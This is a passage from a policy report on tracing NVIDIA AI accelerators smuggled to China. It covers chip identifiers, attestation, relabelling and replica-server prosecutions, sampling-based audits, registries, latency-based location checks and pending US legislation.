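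There is less evidence that manufacturers have changed how they sell. *European components still found in Russian weapons* (Zander, 2026) reports that EU companies insist they follow the rules. That may be true, but their distributors could still be free to sell to anyone. The fall in American companies' indirect exports through China and Hong Kong is more encouraging, but stricter checks by the companies and pressure from Washington could each explain it.

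Date codes would allow a more direct test. After a government sanctions a trader, investigators could look for the same chip models in weapons built over the following two years. If the dates on the chips kept getting newer, Russia would have found another supplier. If the newest date stayed the same from one weapon to the next, the factory would probably be using up its stock.

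## What identifies an AI accelerator, and how false labels have misled inspectors

Unlike most chips found in missiles, each AI accelerator has unique identifiers, including a serial number on its board and a secret key inside the chip. These should make it much easier to trace. But an inspector in a warehouse mostly sees boxes and stickers, and US prosecutors have described two smuggling schemes that exploited this.

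### From the box to the secret key

The accelerators in both cases are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA, the leading American designer of AI chips. In large systems, each GPU sits on a small board of its own, called a module. Eight modules typically share a larger baseboard, which a company such as Super Micro Computer builds into a server. An inspector working inwards from the shipping box can look for six identifiers:

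| Identifier | Who can record it | What it can prove | Can someone move or copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box label | The seller or shipper | What the sender said was in the box | Yes, easily |
| Server serial number | The server maker | Which server this is, and who first bought it | Yes, if it is on a sticker |
| Board serial number | NVIDIA and the server maker | Which module or baseboard this is | Yes, if it is on a sticker |
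| Marks on the chip package | NVIDIA and its factories | The model, and roughly when and where a factory made it | Copying is possible; moving the package usually damages it |
| Number reported by software | NVIDIA | Which GPU appears to be answering | False software could report any number |
| Secret key | NVIDIA certifies the matching public key | That one particular genuine chip is answering | Only by getting the key out of the chip |

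The box label is the weakest evidence, because anyone with a printer can make one. The serial number on a server's sticker is more useful because the maker can look up the sale, but the sticker could have come from another machine. Most servers also store their serial number electronically, and an inspector can compare it with the sticker if the server has power.

The same check works on the boards. NVIDIA's monitoring program, nvidia-smi, reports a serial number that should match the one printed on a data-centre GPU's board. It also reports a UUID number, which doesn't appear on any label. If the printed and reported serial numbers differ, someone has probably changed the label. A module that doesn't match the server maker's build record is less suspicious, because a technician may have installed it to replace a faulty one.

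A heat sink covers the chip package, so an inspector has to dismantle the module to read the marks on the package. These typically include a model code and the date and lot codes found on ordinary chips. It is seldom worth dismantling a working server to read them, but they may be the only identifying marks left on a broken board whose labels have been removed.

Software can report a chip's identifying numbers without anyone opening the server, but the holder controls that server. A dishonest holder could install a program that displays whatever numbers are on the sales record. Only the secret key produces an answer that the holder's software can't fake.

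To show that exporting an NVIDIA board was unlawful, investigators need to identify its exact model as well as its maker, because American export rules depend on what a chip can do. The United States introduced controls in October 2022 and expanded them a year later to cover chips NVIDIA had designed specifically for China, according to a Commerce Department agent's sworn affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025). Under the limits given in the affidavit, a chip needed a licence for China if its "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed, was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.

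### Why the sales records can be better

AI accelerators make up only a small percentage of the nearly one trillion chips sold worldwide each year, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). They are also expensive enough for sellers to track individually. The 85 older A100 GPUs that agents found in the Texas investigation were worth about $663,000, or $7,800 each. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes an attempted order for 232 complete servers at $61,788,560, or $266,330 each.

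At that price, the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case would be about 9,400 machines, though the true number is probably lower because some contained newer and more expensive GPUs. A manufacturer could list that many servers in a spreadsheet, with the customer and delivery address for each. No one could do that for the millions of voltage converters and memory chips that a component maker sells through distributors.

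Sellers of AI accelerators also have more contact with their customers than makers of ordinary chips do. In the case CRN describes, the server maker asked why the supposed Thai buyer was missing from the emails about its own order, and the chip manufacturer also had to vet the purchase. The charges name neither company, but CRN says they are probably Super Micro and NVIDIA.

Repairs give companies another reason to keep records. NVIDIA told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. To apply that policy to a broken GPU, NVIDIA has to match the GPU to a sale, and the serial number is the obvious way to do that.

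The records are also less likely to have been lost than those for older weapon parts. The controls on AI accelerators began in October 2022, so the relevant sales are at most a little over four years old, and the largest sellers are still in business.

But a perfect record of the first sale is of little use if the first buyer is a front company. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that, in a Florida case, the supposed buyer of GPUs bound for China was a property company called Janford Realtor. Prosecutors said it had never completed a property deal. They allege that the scheme sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Gerut. A serial number could have led an investigator from one of those GPUs directly to Janford, but the investigator would have needed other evidence to follow the GPU to China.

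Resale causes a similar problem. Fox found that a Singapore company had bought the 85 A100s from a retailer in Massachusetts, so at least one company stood between NVIDIA and the buyer. A small reseller may know how many GPUs it sold but have no record of which ones.

Investigators may soon have government licence records to consult as well as sellers' records. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, except for buyers headquartered in the United States. A licence application names an end user whom investigators can check, but this won't help much if officials accept a front company's paperwork as readily as a seller did.

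### How attestation works

In attestation, a chip proves cryptographically that it holds a secret key placed in it at manufacture. NVIDIA (2025) defines device attestation more broadly, as a process in which a device proves its authenticity or identity to another party, including checks for tampering with its hardware or software. To find out which chip is in a server, an inspector needs only the proof of identity.

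A developer's post on NVIDIA's support forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out the sequence for the company's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200:

1. The inspector's computer generates a nonce, a random number for use in this check only.
2. It sends the nonce to the GPU through the driver, the software that lets a computer control the GPU.
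3. A processor inside the GPU prepares a report containing the nonce and a set of measurements, which are short codes describing the state of the GPU. The chip signs this report with its secret key.
4. The inspector's computer obtains the GPU's certificate, a signed statement from NVIDIA that a certain public key belongs to a genuine GPU. It checks that the certificate leads back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked it.
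5. It uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the report contains the nonce it sent.
6. It compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA has published for that hardware and software.

To trace the chip, the inspector then has to compare its identity with the sales record. NVIDIA's procedure does not include this comparison, so tracing requires that someone recorded which identity belongs to which sale.

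The mathematics can be written in two lines. If *k* is the secret key, *K* the public key, *n* the nonce and *m* the measurements, the chip calculates a signature *s*, which the inspector checks:

*s* = Sign(*k*, *n* and *m*)

Verify(*K*, *n* and *m*, *s*) = true or false

Nobody can feasibly work out the secret key *k* from the public key *K*, so a valid signature means that something holding *k* produced it. The nonce prevents someone from recording an answer while the real GPU is present and replaying it later. With a 256-bit nonce, the chance that an old answer contains the right nonce is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, which is effectively zero.

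To use attestation, an inspector first needs a working machine. NVIDIA's *Attestation* specifies an H100 or later GPU that supports confidential computing, a feature that protects data while the GPU is processing it. It also requires a suitable driver and a protected virtual machine, a software environment isolated from the rest of the server. The 85 A100s in the Texas investigation were too old to meet that standard. An inspector also can't check a loose baseboard this way until someone installs it in a compatible server.

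To run the check, an inspector needs the holder's cooperation or the legal power to proceed without it, because someone has to switch on the server, install the right software and possibly interrupt a customer's work. In a warehouse full of boxed servers, an inspector could unpack some and check them, but this would take much longer than walking along the shelves with a list of serial numbers.

The inspector also has to trust NVIDIA, because the whole check relies on certificates that the company supplies through a public web service. Intel offers its own attestation service, but for NVIDIA GPUs it forwards the evidence to NVIDIA's service and passes on the result, so it doesn't provide a check independent of the GPU's maker.

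Outside researchers can examine parts of the system, but with difficulty. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes the lack of public specifications and uses scattered sources to piece together how the process works. A court or a foreign government would therefore have to take NVIDIA's word for much of the design, although this isn't evidence of a flaw in the keys.

NVIDIA warns that a Hopper GPU can also fail the check because of a legitimate repair. When the company permanently switches off a faulty memory channel, the GPU's measurements change, and older drivers don't recognise the new values. The failure is in step 6 and is not evidence against the signature or the certificate. An inspector checking identity should therefore look at the result of each step, because a GPU with a valid signature but unexpected measurements is very different from one that can't produce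 a signature.

Even a perfect attestation result does not show where the chip is. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items that the current version of its result can give about a GPU, including the hardware model, a device identity, the software versions and whether the nonce matched. None of them gives the chip's location, owner or buyer.

The answer can also be relayed over a network. A computer in the room could pass the inspector's nonce to a real GPU in another country and send back a valid signature. This would prove that the GPU exists and works, but not that it is in the room. Disconnecting the server from outside networks makes this harder, but the inspector would then need to have NVIDIA's certificates and reference values ready, or send the signed report for checking over a separate connection.

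### Real processors labelled as adapters

On 12 May 2025, an undercover agent from the US Commerce Department visited a warehouse in New Jersey and watched two workers putting new labels on NVIDIA baseboards. The labels covered NVIDIA's product codes and had the brand name "Sandkyan". When the agent asked why, one worker said it was for "export purposes". Investigators searched for a company or brand called Sandkyan and found none.

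Agents returned the next day. According to Fox, labels on the boxes described the contents as an "adapter group" made in Taiwan, with new product numbers, serial numbers and QR codes. An investigator would have learned nothing by sending those serial numbers to NVIDIA, because both the numbers and the brand name were false.

A New York shipping company had filed export declarations for "adapters" since March 2025, giving a freight facility near Toronto's airport as the destination. It declared that the goods needed no licence and left the export classification blank. A customs officer who compared a box's label with its declaration would have found the same fictitious product on both. To discover the deception, the officer would have had to open the box and recognise a GPU baseboard.

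Agents seized the goods, worth about $30.3 million. They identified 91 baseboards with eight H200 GPUs each and 20 with A100s. Their inventory also lists 23 NVIDIA baseboards whose part and model were unknown "due to label modifications", so the false labels prevented agents from identifying about one baseboard in six. Agents could not classify another 140 H200 units for export purposes because they didn't know the exact specifications.

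The smugglers' inventory suggests that the 23 baseboards the agents hadn't identified contained A100s. After the goods disappeared from the warehouse, the people waiting for them believed the undercover agent had stolen them and agreed to pay him $1 million for their return. They first sent six people to inspect the goods, with an inventory that listed 43 A100 modules. Fox doesn't make the comparison, but that equals the 20 A100 baseboards the agents had identified plus the 23 they hadn't. The inventory also listed two whole servers and 29 motherboards, which together equal the 31 servers the agents detained.

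Those six people also opened every box, compared the contents with photographs and counted them. False labels can't easily defeat that kind of inspection, but the six had the advantage of knowing that the labels were false.

On 28 May an employee of a company in Virginia told agents that its office was storing a separate batch of NVIDIA GPUs. A contact linked to a Chinese technology company told the employee to remove the labels, and he gave the labels to the agents afterwards. On 3 June agents found the GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse, labelled "contactor controllers". They later opened all 26 boxes and counted 85 A100s.

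If the removed labels had serial numbers, NVIDIA could use them to identify the original GPUs and their first buyer. According to the affidavit, agents followed the shipment through the employee's photographs, a bill of lading and a visit to the warehouse. It doesn't report that anyone used the labels to trace the GPUs.

Courts have so far established only part of this. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs. Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026.

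The relabelling allegations mainly concern two other men. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong directed the workers who put on the Sandkyan labels, and that Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia company, organised the inspection and helped to prepare a false story for the authorities. Both were in custody when the government announced the case in December 2025, and the claims against them were still allegations. The affidavit also says Yuan told the employee not to put false labels on the 85 GPUs, which is in his favour or at least shows caution. According to the employee, Yuan thought they would look suspicious.

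### Worthless replicas labelled as servers

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors in New York say labels made non-working replicas look like valuable servers, so that inspectors would think the real ones had never left South-East Asia. The labels in the Texas case had instead disguised valuable GPUs as cheap parts.

The indictment, made public on 19 March 2026, charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their end user. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan and on to the buyer, after which a logistics company put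 them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The group allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's own compliance staff had doubts as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases meant to show that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its orders.

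In August 2025 Super Micro audited the buyer's stock. EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at replicas. At the $266,330 per server in the other case, 2,107 real servers would have been worth about $560 million. A company that had borrowed or spent that much on AI hardware would normally want to switch it on, so finding the servers in storage should have worried an auditor even if every serial number had been correct.

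Some of the replicas were still there in December, when the Commerce Department came to check the same buyer's purchases. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly moved labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Security cameras recorded them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the visit. EconoTimes adds that he allegedly pretended to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

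Good sales records could have made this deception more convincing. Suppose an inspector has the manufacturer's list of every serial number sold to the buyer, and finds each number on a box in the buyer's warehouse. These matches show only that the stickers are there, but an inspector who trusts the list is likely to conclude, wrongly, that nothing is missing.

An inspector could have exposed the replicas without cryptography by plugging one in, since they didn't work, or by opening one and looking for the baseboard and its eight GPUs. The board serial numbers in a real server should also match the maker's build record. Cryptographic attestation would become more useful if smugglers responded with better replicas, such as servers that start normally but contain older or cheaper GPUs.

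Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

The plea settles Sun's guilt on those counts, but it doesn't prove the case against the other two men. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang has not appeared. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, the company said in August 2026 that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. It has an interest in denying that they knew, but prosecutors also describe its compliance team as a target of the deception.

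### What exposed the schemes

As far as the published records show, neither case began with someone tracing a serial number. In the Texas investigation, agents learned about the New Jersey pallets on 10 May 2025 from an interview with a representative of the logistics company storing them. The undercover visit confirmed what was in the boxes, and the employee in Virginia led agents to the 85 A100s. Customs filings and messages between the suspects then helped connect the shipments.

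Covering Katy, a local news site in Texas, reports that Commerce agents had already stopped one of Hsu's shipments, containing 32 chips, in Atlanta on 24 February, almost eleven weeks before that interview. It is less clear what led them there. Fox's affidavit begins its account of the New Jersey operation in May, and Fox writes that it leaves out much of what investigators know. Serial numbers may have helped investigators, but the affidavit mentions them only as part of the false labels.

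The Department of Justice has not said what first exposed the Super Micro scheme. The compliance team's suspicions or a tip from an insider may have done so. The department has described encrypted messages about orders and destinations in China, false documents and the camera footage as evidence. The footage is powerful evidence of intent because an honest company has no reason to prepare thousands of replicas for an audit. A missing server or a mismatched number would not be, since an honest company can lose track of equipment or mix up its labels.

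The attempted order for 232 servers came to light early in 2024, when the Commerce Department received an anonymous email accusing an American company of trying to send controlled hardware to China. The email included screenshots of messages. At about the same time, the order was put on hold because the sellers had questions about the Thai buyer, and the server maker returned the deposit. The sale failed before delivery, so there were no diverted servers to trace. CRN reports that prosecutors charged three people over the plan in March 2026.

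## Whether a trace could establish that AI accelerators were diverted

When a missile comes down in the country under attack, investigators can collect it, open it and photograph every part. They are unlikely to get the same access to a diverted AI accelerator, because its buyer usually runs it in a guarded data centre in a country whose government has no reason to let American inspectors in. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI computing research group Epoch AI, reports that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal inside China. The police there therefore have no offence to investigate.

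Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had taken computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, about 3 per cent of the world's total. Its 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. There seems to be no published case of anyone using a serial number to trace a smuggled GPU from a Chinese data centre back to its first buyer.

### The six claims for one GPU

Suppose an investigator does get to examine an H200 in a data centre in Shenzhen. The claims that make up a full case would then stand as follows:

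| Claim | How an investigator could prove it for this H200 |
|---|---|
| This is the item | Read the board's serial number and have the chip prove its identity through attestation |
| NVIDIA made it | The same attestation proves this |
| A known firm sold it to a known buyer | Ask NVIDIA and the server maker for the sales record |
| It left lawful trade at a known point | Find shipping papers, messages or a witness, since the first buyer may be a front company |
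| It reached China in breach of the controls | Show that no licence covered this unit |
| A known person or company is responsible | Show what they knew |

Inquiries into missile parts often fail to establish one of the first three claims because parts are counterfeit, serial numbers are missing or letters go unanswered. For an H200, those three claims should be the easy ones to establish. Getting access to the GPU is the hard part, and the investigator must then still prove how it left lawful trade and who was to blame.

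According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), NVIDIA and the server makers aren't liable for what a reseller does later unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. But a seller that sees warning signs must ask questions, and it may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. Foreign resellers are liable too. The United States can impose civil penalties on them by itself, but to try them criminally it must arrest them, which may require extradition.

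### Evidence from outside the data centre

Customs officers can seize GPUs in transit, as American agents did with the relabelled baseboards in New Jersey. A seizure gives investigators hardware with serial numbers, but it proves only that someone tried to export it. For shipments that got through, investigators need records or an admission. Epoch AI relied on a plea deal to count 1,776 H100s from the Houston company Hao Global as having reached China.

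The resale market in China is the nearest equivalent to wreckage, because outsiders can get access to the chips there. Epoch AI cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and a *New York Times* investigation that found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell controlled chips. One vendor described a single order for 2,000 chips. An investigator who bought one GPU in Shenzhen would have proof that it was in China, and NVIDIA could use the GPU's serial number to look up the first buyer.

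Buying a GPU to read its label could be dangerous for the buyer, and a photograph from the seller is a poor substitute because it may show the label of someone else's GPU. An investigator abroad could instead ask the seller for an attestation, but that wouldn't show where the GPU was.

Repair shops may be an underused source of evidence. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips. At the same failure rate, about 2,100 of those would need replacing every year, and NVIDIA won't service them. Someone in China is therefore probably handling a steady supply of broken boards, many with their serial numbers still on them.

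Insiders have so far been more useful than hardware. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report smuggling, according to a statement from Senator Warner's office (2026). New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026) reports that they could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, though the bill still needed the House's approval. A reward that size gives a warehouse worker a strong reason to report smuggling but also a reason to exaggerate, so investigators would want the worker's photographs of serial numbers as well as an account of what happened.

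Tender documents are weaker evidence. A Chinese university's invitation to bid on servers with H100s shows only that it wants them, and a published award shows only that a supplier promised to deliver them. Neither document would normally include a serial number, so an investigator couldn't use it to connect the purchase to a sale by NVIDIA.

Software logs can identify a particular GPU. If monitoring software reports a GPU's number to NVIDIA from a Chinese internet address, the company has a good lead. But the user can route the connection through another country, keep the machine offline or forge any log that the chip hasn't signed.

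### NVIDIA modules in Russian weapons

Some NVIDIA hardware does land in the victim's territory. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) describes a Jetson Orin, a small computer module that can run AI software, inside a new Russian cruise missile. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, marks on the processor date its packaging to October 2025. Russia therefore finished the missile at most ten months before Ukraine announced the find in August 2026.

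Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, counted nine NVIDIA entries among the 6,377 component records in Ukraine's public database in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that forensic teams identified another NVIDIA module in a drone that chose its own target. Jackson notes that few people have publicly tried to trace the modules, and no one seems to have published a trace of one to its first buyer.

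American export rules are looser for these modules than for an H100, and don't usually stop a shop from selling them to hobbyists and laboratories abroad. NVIDIA called them "consumer-grade products" in a statement to Tom's Hardware, quoted in *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone*. Russia is the exception because of the bans that followed its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. As with many other chips in Russian missiles, the first sale could therefore be lawful and the diversion could come later.

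NVIDIA has said that it "cannot track products after they are sold" and that used Jetsons are available from many resellers, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found*. This explanation is believable for a cheap module but less convincing for a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. NVIDIA has since started to track some of those servers.

### A GPU that is missing and a GPU that is in China

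Investigators who can't get into a Chinese data centre may still be able to count GPUs in the country that was supposed to receive them. That count could show that GPUs are missing from a declared site, but not that they are in China.

The largest published shortfall concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. NVIDIA catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained.

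A gap that large is suspicious, but it could have innocent explanations. Some GPUs may have been in crates or on their way to a data centre when NVIDIA counted, and Megaspeed may have sold others lawfully. Epoch AI includes the 50,000 in its list of alleged diversions, but its model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

To prove that a GPU is missing, an investigator needs a record of where it should be and a reliable check that it isn't there. The record often doesn't exist. Until the licence rules of November 2026, many buyers in Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence, so they had no licensed address where the chips had to stay. Avellar and Grunewald point out that general US record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs, though a special class of approved data centres must keep such logs and report twice a year.

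To prove that a GPU is in China, somebody has to see it there, or shipping papers and testimony have to cover its journey, or the GPU has to respond to a test that fixes its position. The investigator must then show that its presence is unlawful, which depends on the model:

| Model found in China | Could it be there lawfully? |
|---|---|
| A100 | Yes, if it arrived before the controls of October 2022 |
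| H20 | Often, because NVIDIA designed it to meet the American limits and sold it in China until new restrictions in April 2025 |
| H200 | Yes, if a licence covered that unit |
| B200 | Very unlikely, because the United States has not opened the Chinese market to this generation |

Diversion is harder to establish for the H200 because the United States decided to allow its sale to Chinese companies (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). Washington still permits such sales case by case, although NVIDIA has stopped selling the chip to them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A photograph of an H200 in Beijing used to be strong evidence of smuggling. Now an investigator has to compare the chip's serial number with the licence and delivery records, and a smuggler could mix diverted units with licensed ones.

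Lawful resale mostly complicates the interpretation of a finding that a GPU is missing. If a Malaysian company sells its old servers to a company in Thailand, an inspector may find empty racks even though no chips were diverted. The investigator has to follow the servers to the new owner before drawing any conclusion, and the new owner may have sold them too.

Both kinds of evidence can be misread because GPUs can be used remotely. Chinese companies have been able to rent GPUs in other countries, generally lawfully, so a Chinese AI model trained on H100s doesn't show that any H100s went to China. Since 19 November 2026, an overseas data centre has needed an American licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). That is roughly 760 H100s.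 Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. A GPU can therefore be where it is supposed to be while its owner breaks the rules, and only customer records or usage logs would show the breach.

### How many checks it takes

No inspector can look at every GPU, but a random sample can show whether a large share has gone. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a large stock is missing and that a check on a missing unit notices the problem with probability *s*. Any one random check then finds a missing unit with probability *fs*. The chance that *n* checks find at least one is:

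P = 1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the GPUs are missing and inspectors detect every missing GPU they check for, 59 checks give 95 per cent confidence of finding at least one. They need 119 checks if they detect only half of them, and 598 if they detect one in ten. If they can't detect any, as when they accept labelled replicas as real servers, no number of checks is enough.

Stock size hardly matters when the stock is large, but an inspector who never checks the same unit twice needs fewer checks for a small one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which is about auditing data, gives the exact formula. If 5 of 100 servers are missing, the formula gives 45 checks instead of 59. The paper also distinguishes selecting a bad item from recognising it, which is why *s* belongs in the calculation.

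*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the American think tank CNAS, is the best-known proposal for checking AI chips. It calculated that 229 inspections would give 90 per cent confidence of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips from a stock of a million. The calculation leaves out *s*, so it assumes that every inspection works. If inspectors recognised only half of the missing chips they checked, they would need about 460 inspections.

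If 3 per cent of the world's GPUs are in China unlawfully, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, perfect checks on a random sample of only 99 GPUs would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But nobody has a list of the world's GPUs to sample from, and nobody can be sure the checks would work.

Repeating a check doesn't help if the same trick defeats it every time. The formula treats each check as an independent chance to notice a problem. Suppose there is an even chance that the smugglers' replicas pass every inspection, and that otherwise the inspectors catch every missing unit. Their chance of finding a missing unit then can't rise above 50 per cent, however many checks they make. They would do better to use two different methods, such as opening some servers and asking for attestations from others.

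Inspectors also have to allow for clerical errors. If 1 per cent of GPUs are gone and another 1 per cent fail the check because of such errors, about half of the failures will be innocent. Nor can inspectors tell much from one missing unit about how many others are missing. An inspector who finds three missing in 59 checks can conclude only that the true share is probably between 1 and 14 per cent, even if every check was accurate.

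### Registries, returned chips and inspections

CNAS proposed that BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, keep a registry of exported AI chips and their owners. Owners would have to report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* describes a similar scheme, with random checks that registered owners still have their chips.

A registry would make a missing GPU much more useful as evidence. At present an owner can say that it sold the GPU last year and kept no paperwork. If owners had to report resales, an owner who said this would be admitting a breach. But BIS would depend on foreign governments and resellers to keep the entries up to date after the first export. The registry would also tell the US government exactly how much computing power each owner has, and competitors and foreign spies would want that information.

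CNAS suggested checking the entries cheaply by asking owners to post a few randomly chosen chips to an American trade office. Avellar and Grunewald would allow 24 to 48 hours and require a well-known courier, so that the package's tracking record shows where it was sent from. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from China in time, though someone could still fly from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur with one in a suitcase and give it to the courier there. To do that, the smugglers would have to know who now had that particular chip and get it back, which is unlikely once they have sold thousands.

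CNAS estimated that this programme would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. Nearly all of the money would go on staff and offices. Each extra inspection would add only about $200, so the programme could afford to spend more on making each one reliable.

The burden on data centres also looks modest. CNAS proposes inspecting one chip in 2,000 each year, while the supercomputing centre in Avellar and Grunewald's example already replaced nine in 2,000 because of faults. They also suggest lending owners a spare while the original is away.

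Inspectors can learn more by visiting. Avellar and Grunewald would have them test the equipment, look for stickers that have been moved, and check the identity of the people showing them round. BIS made only about 1,000 end-use checks of all kinds in 2021, according to CNAS, so it would have to reserve visits for the riskiest buyers.

Even a careful visit shows only where the GPUs were that day. One Chinese broker told reporters that a $120 million order was large enough that NVIDIA sent staff to inspect the installation. Epoch AI nevertheless counts the 2,400 GPUs in that order as smuggled.

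Inspection by video is cheaper, but the owner controls what the camera sees. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI could now generate fake live video of a full data centre. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff to open a particular server or hold up a code, though neither check proves what is in the unopened servers.

### Location checks

A GPU can also help to prove where it is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends it a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to come back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* must satisfy:

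*d* ≤ *ct* / 2

Each thousandth of a second between a landmark's question and the GPU's answer allows for at most 150 km between them. If a GPU answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in two thousandths of a second, it is within 300 km and can't be in China, which is well over 1,000 km away. A computer in Kuala Lumpur can't answer for a GPU in Shenzhen, because it would need either the GPU's secret key or time to forward the question.

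A slow answer proves much less than a quick one, because the GPU may be far away, the network may be busy, or the owner may have added a delay on purpose. No answer could mean that the GPU is in China, in a crate, or broken. Location checks are good at confirming that a GPU is where it should be, and can help to show that one is missing. They can show that a GPU is in China only if it quickly answers a landmark in or very near China, and a careful smuggler would prevent this by keeping the GPU offline.

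Avellar and Grunewald describe ways to defeat the method. Someone could take over a landmark server and falsify its timings. A private fibre line can also make a GPU look closer than it is if the operator estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds. Using the speed of light avoids that mistake but gives a looser limit on the distance. The method also doesn't work until someone installs the GPU and connects it to a network. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly went on to China in unmarked boxes, so the buyer may never have switched them on. A rule that every GPU must report by a certain date after delivery would at least have shown that the GPUs in those servers had not reported.

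Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Developers have already built a basic version that works on H100s.

NVIDIA now has its own system, Fleet Intelligence, which uses server data and communication delays to assess whether GPUs are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the system. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that buy GPUs and rent out their computing power. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the system is free and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, and that NVIDIA will also keep visiting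 customers' sites after delivery.

That is a small share of the world stock, which Epoch AI's figures imply was equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article also cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the water, if a licence covers only one of them.

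### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's position

Congress is close to requiring some form of checking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors published the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed this on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval the measure needed to join the defence bill. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 4 December, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

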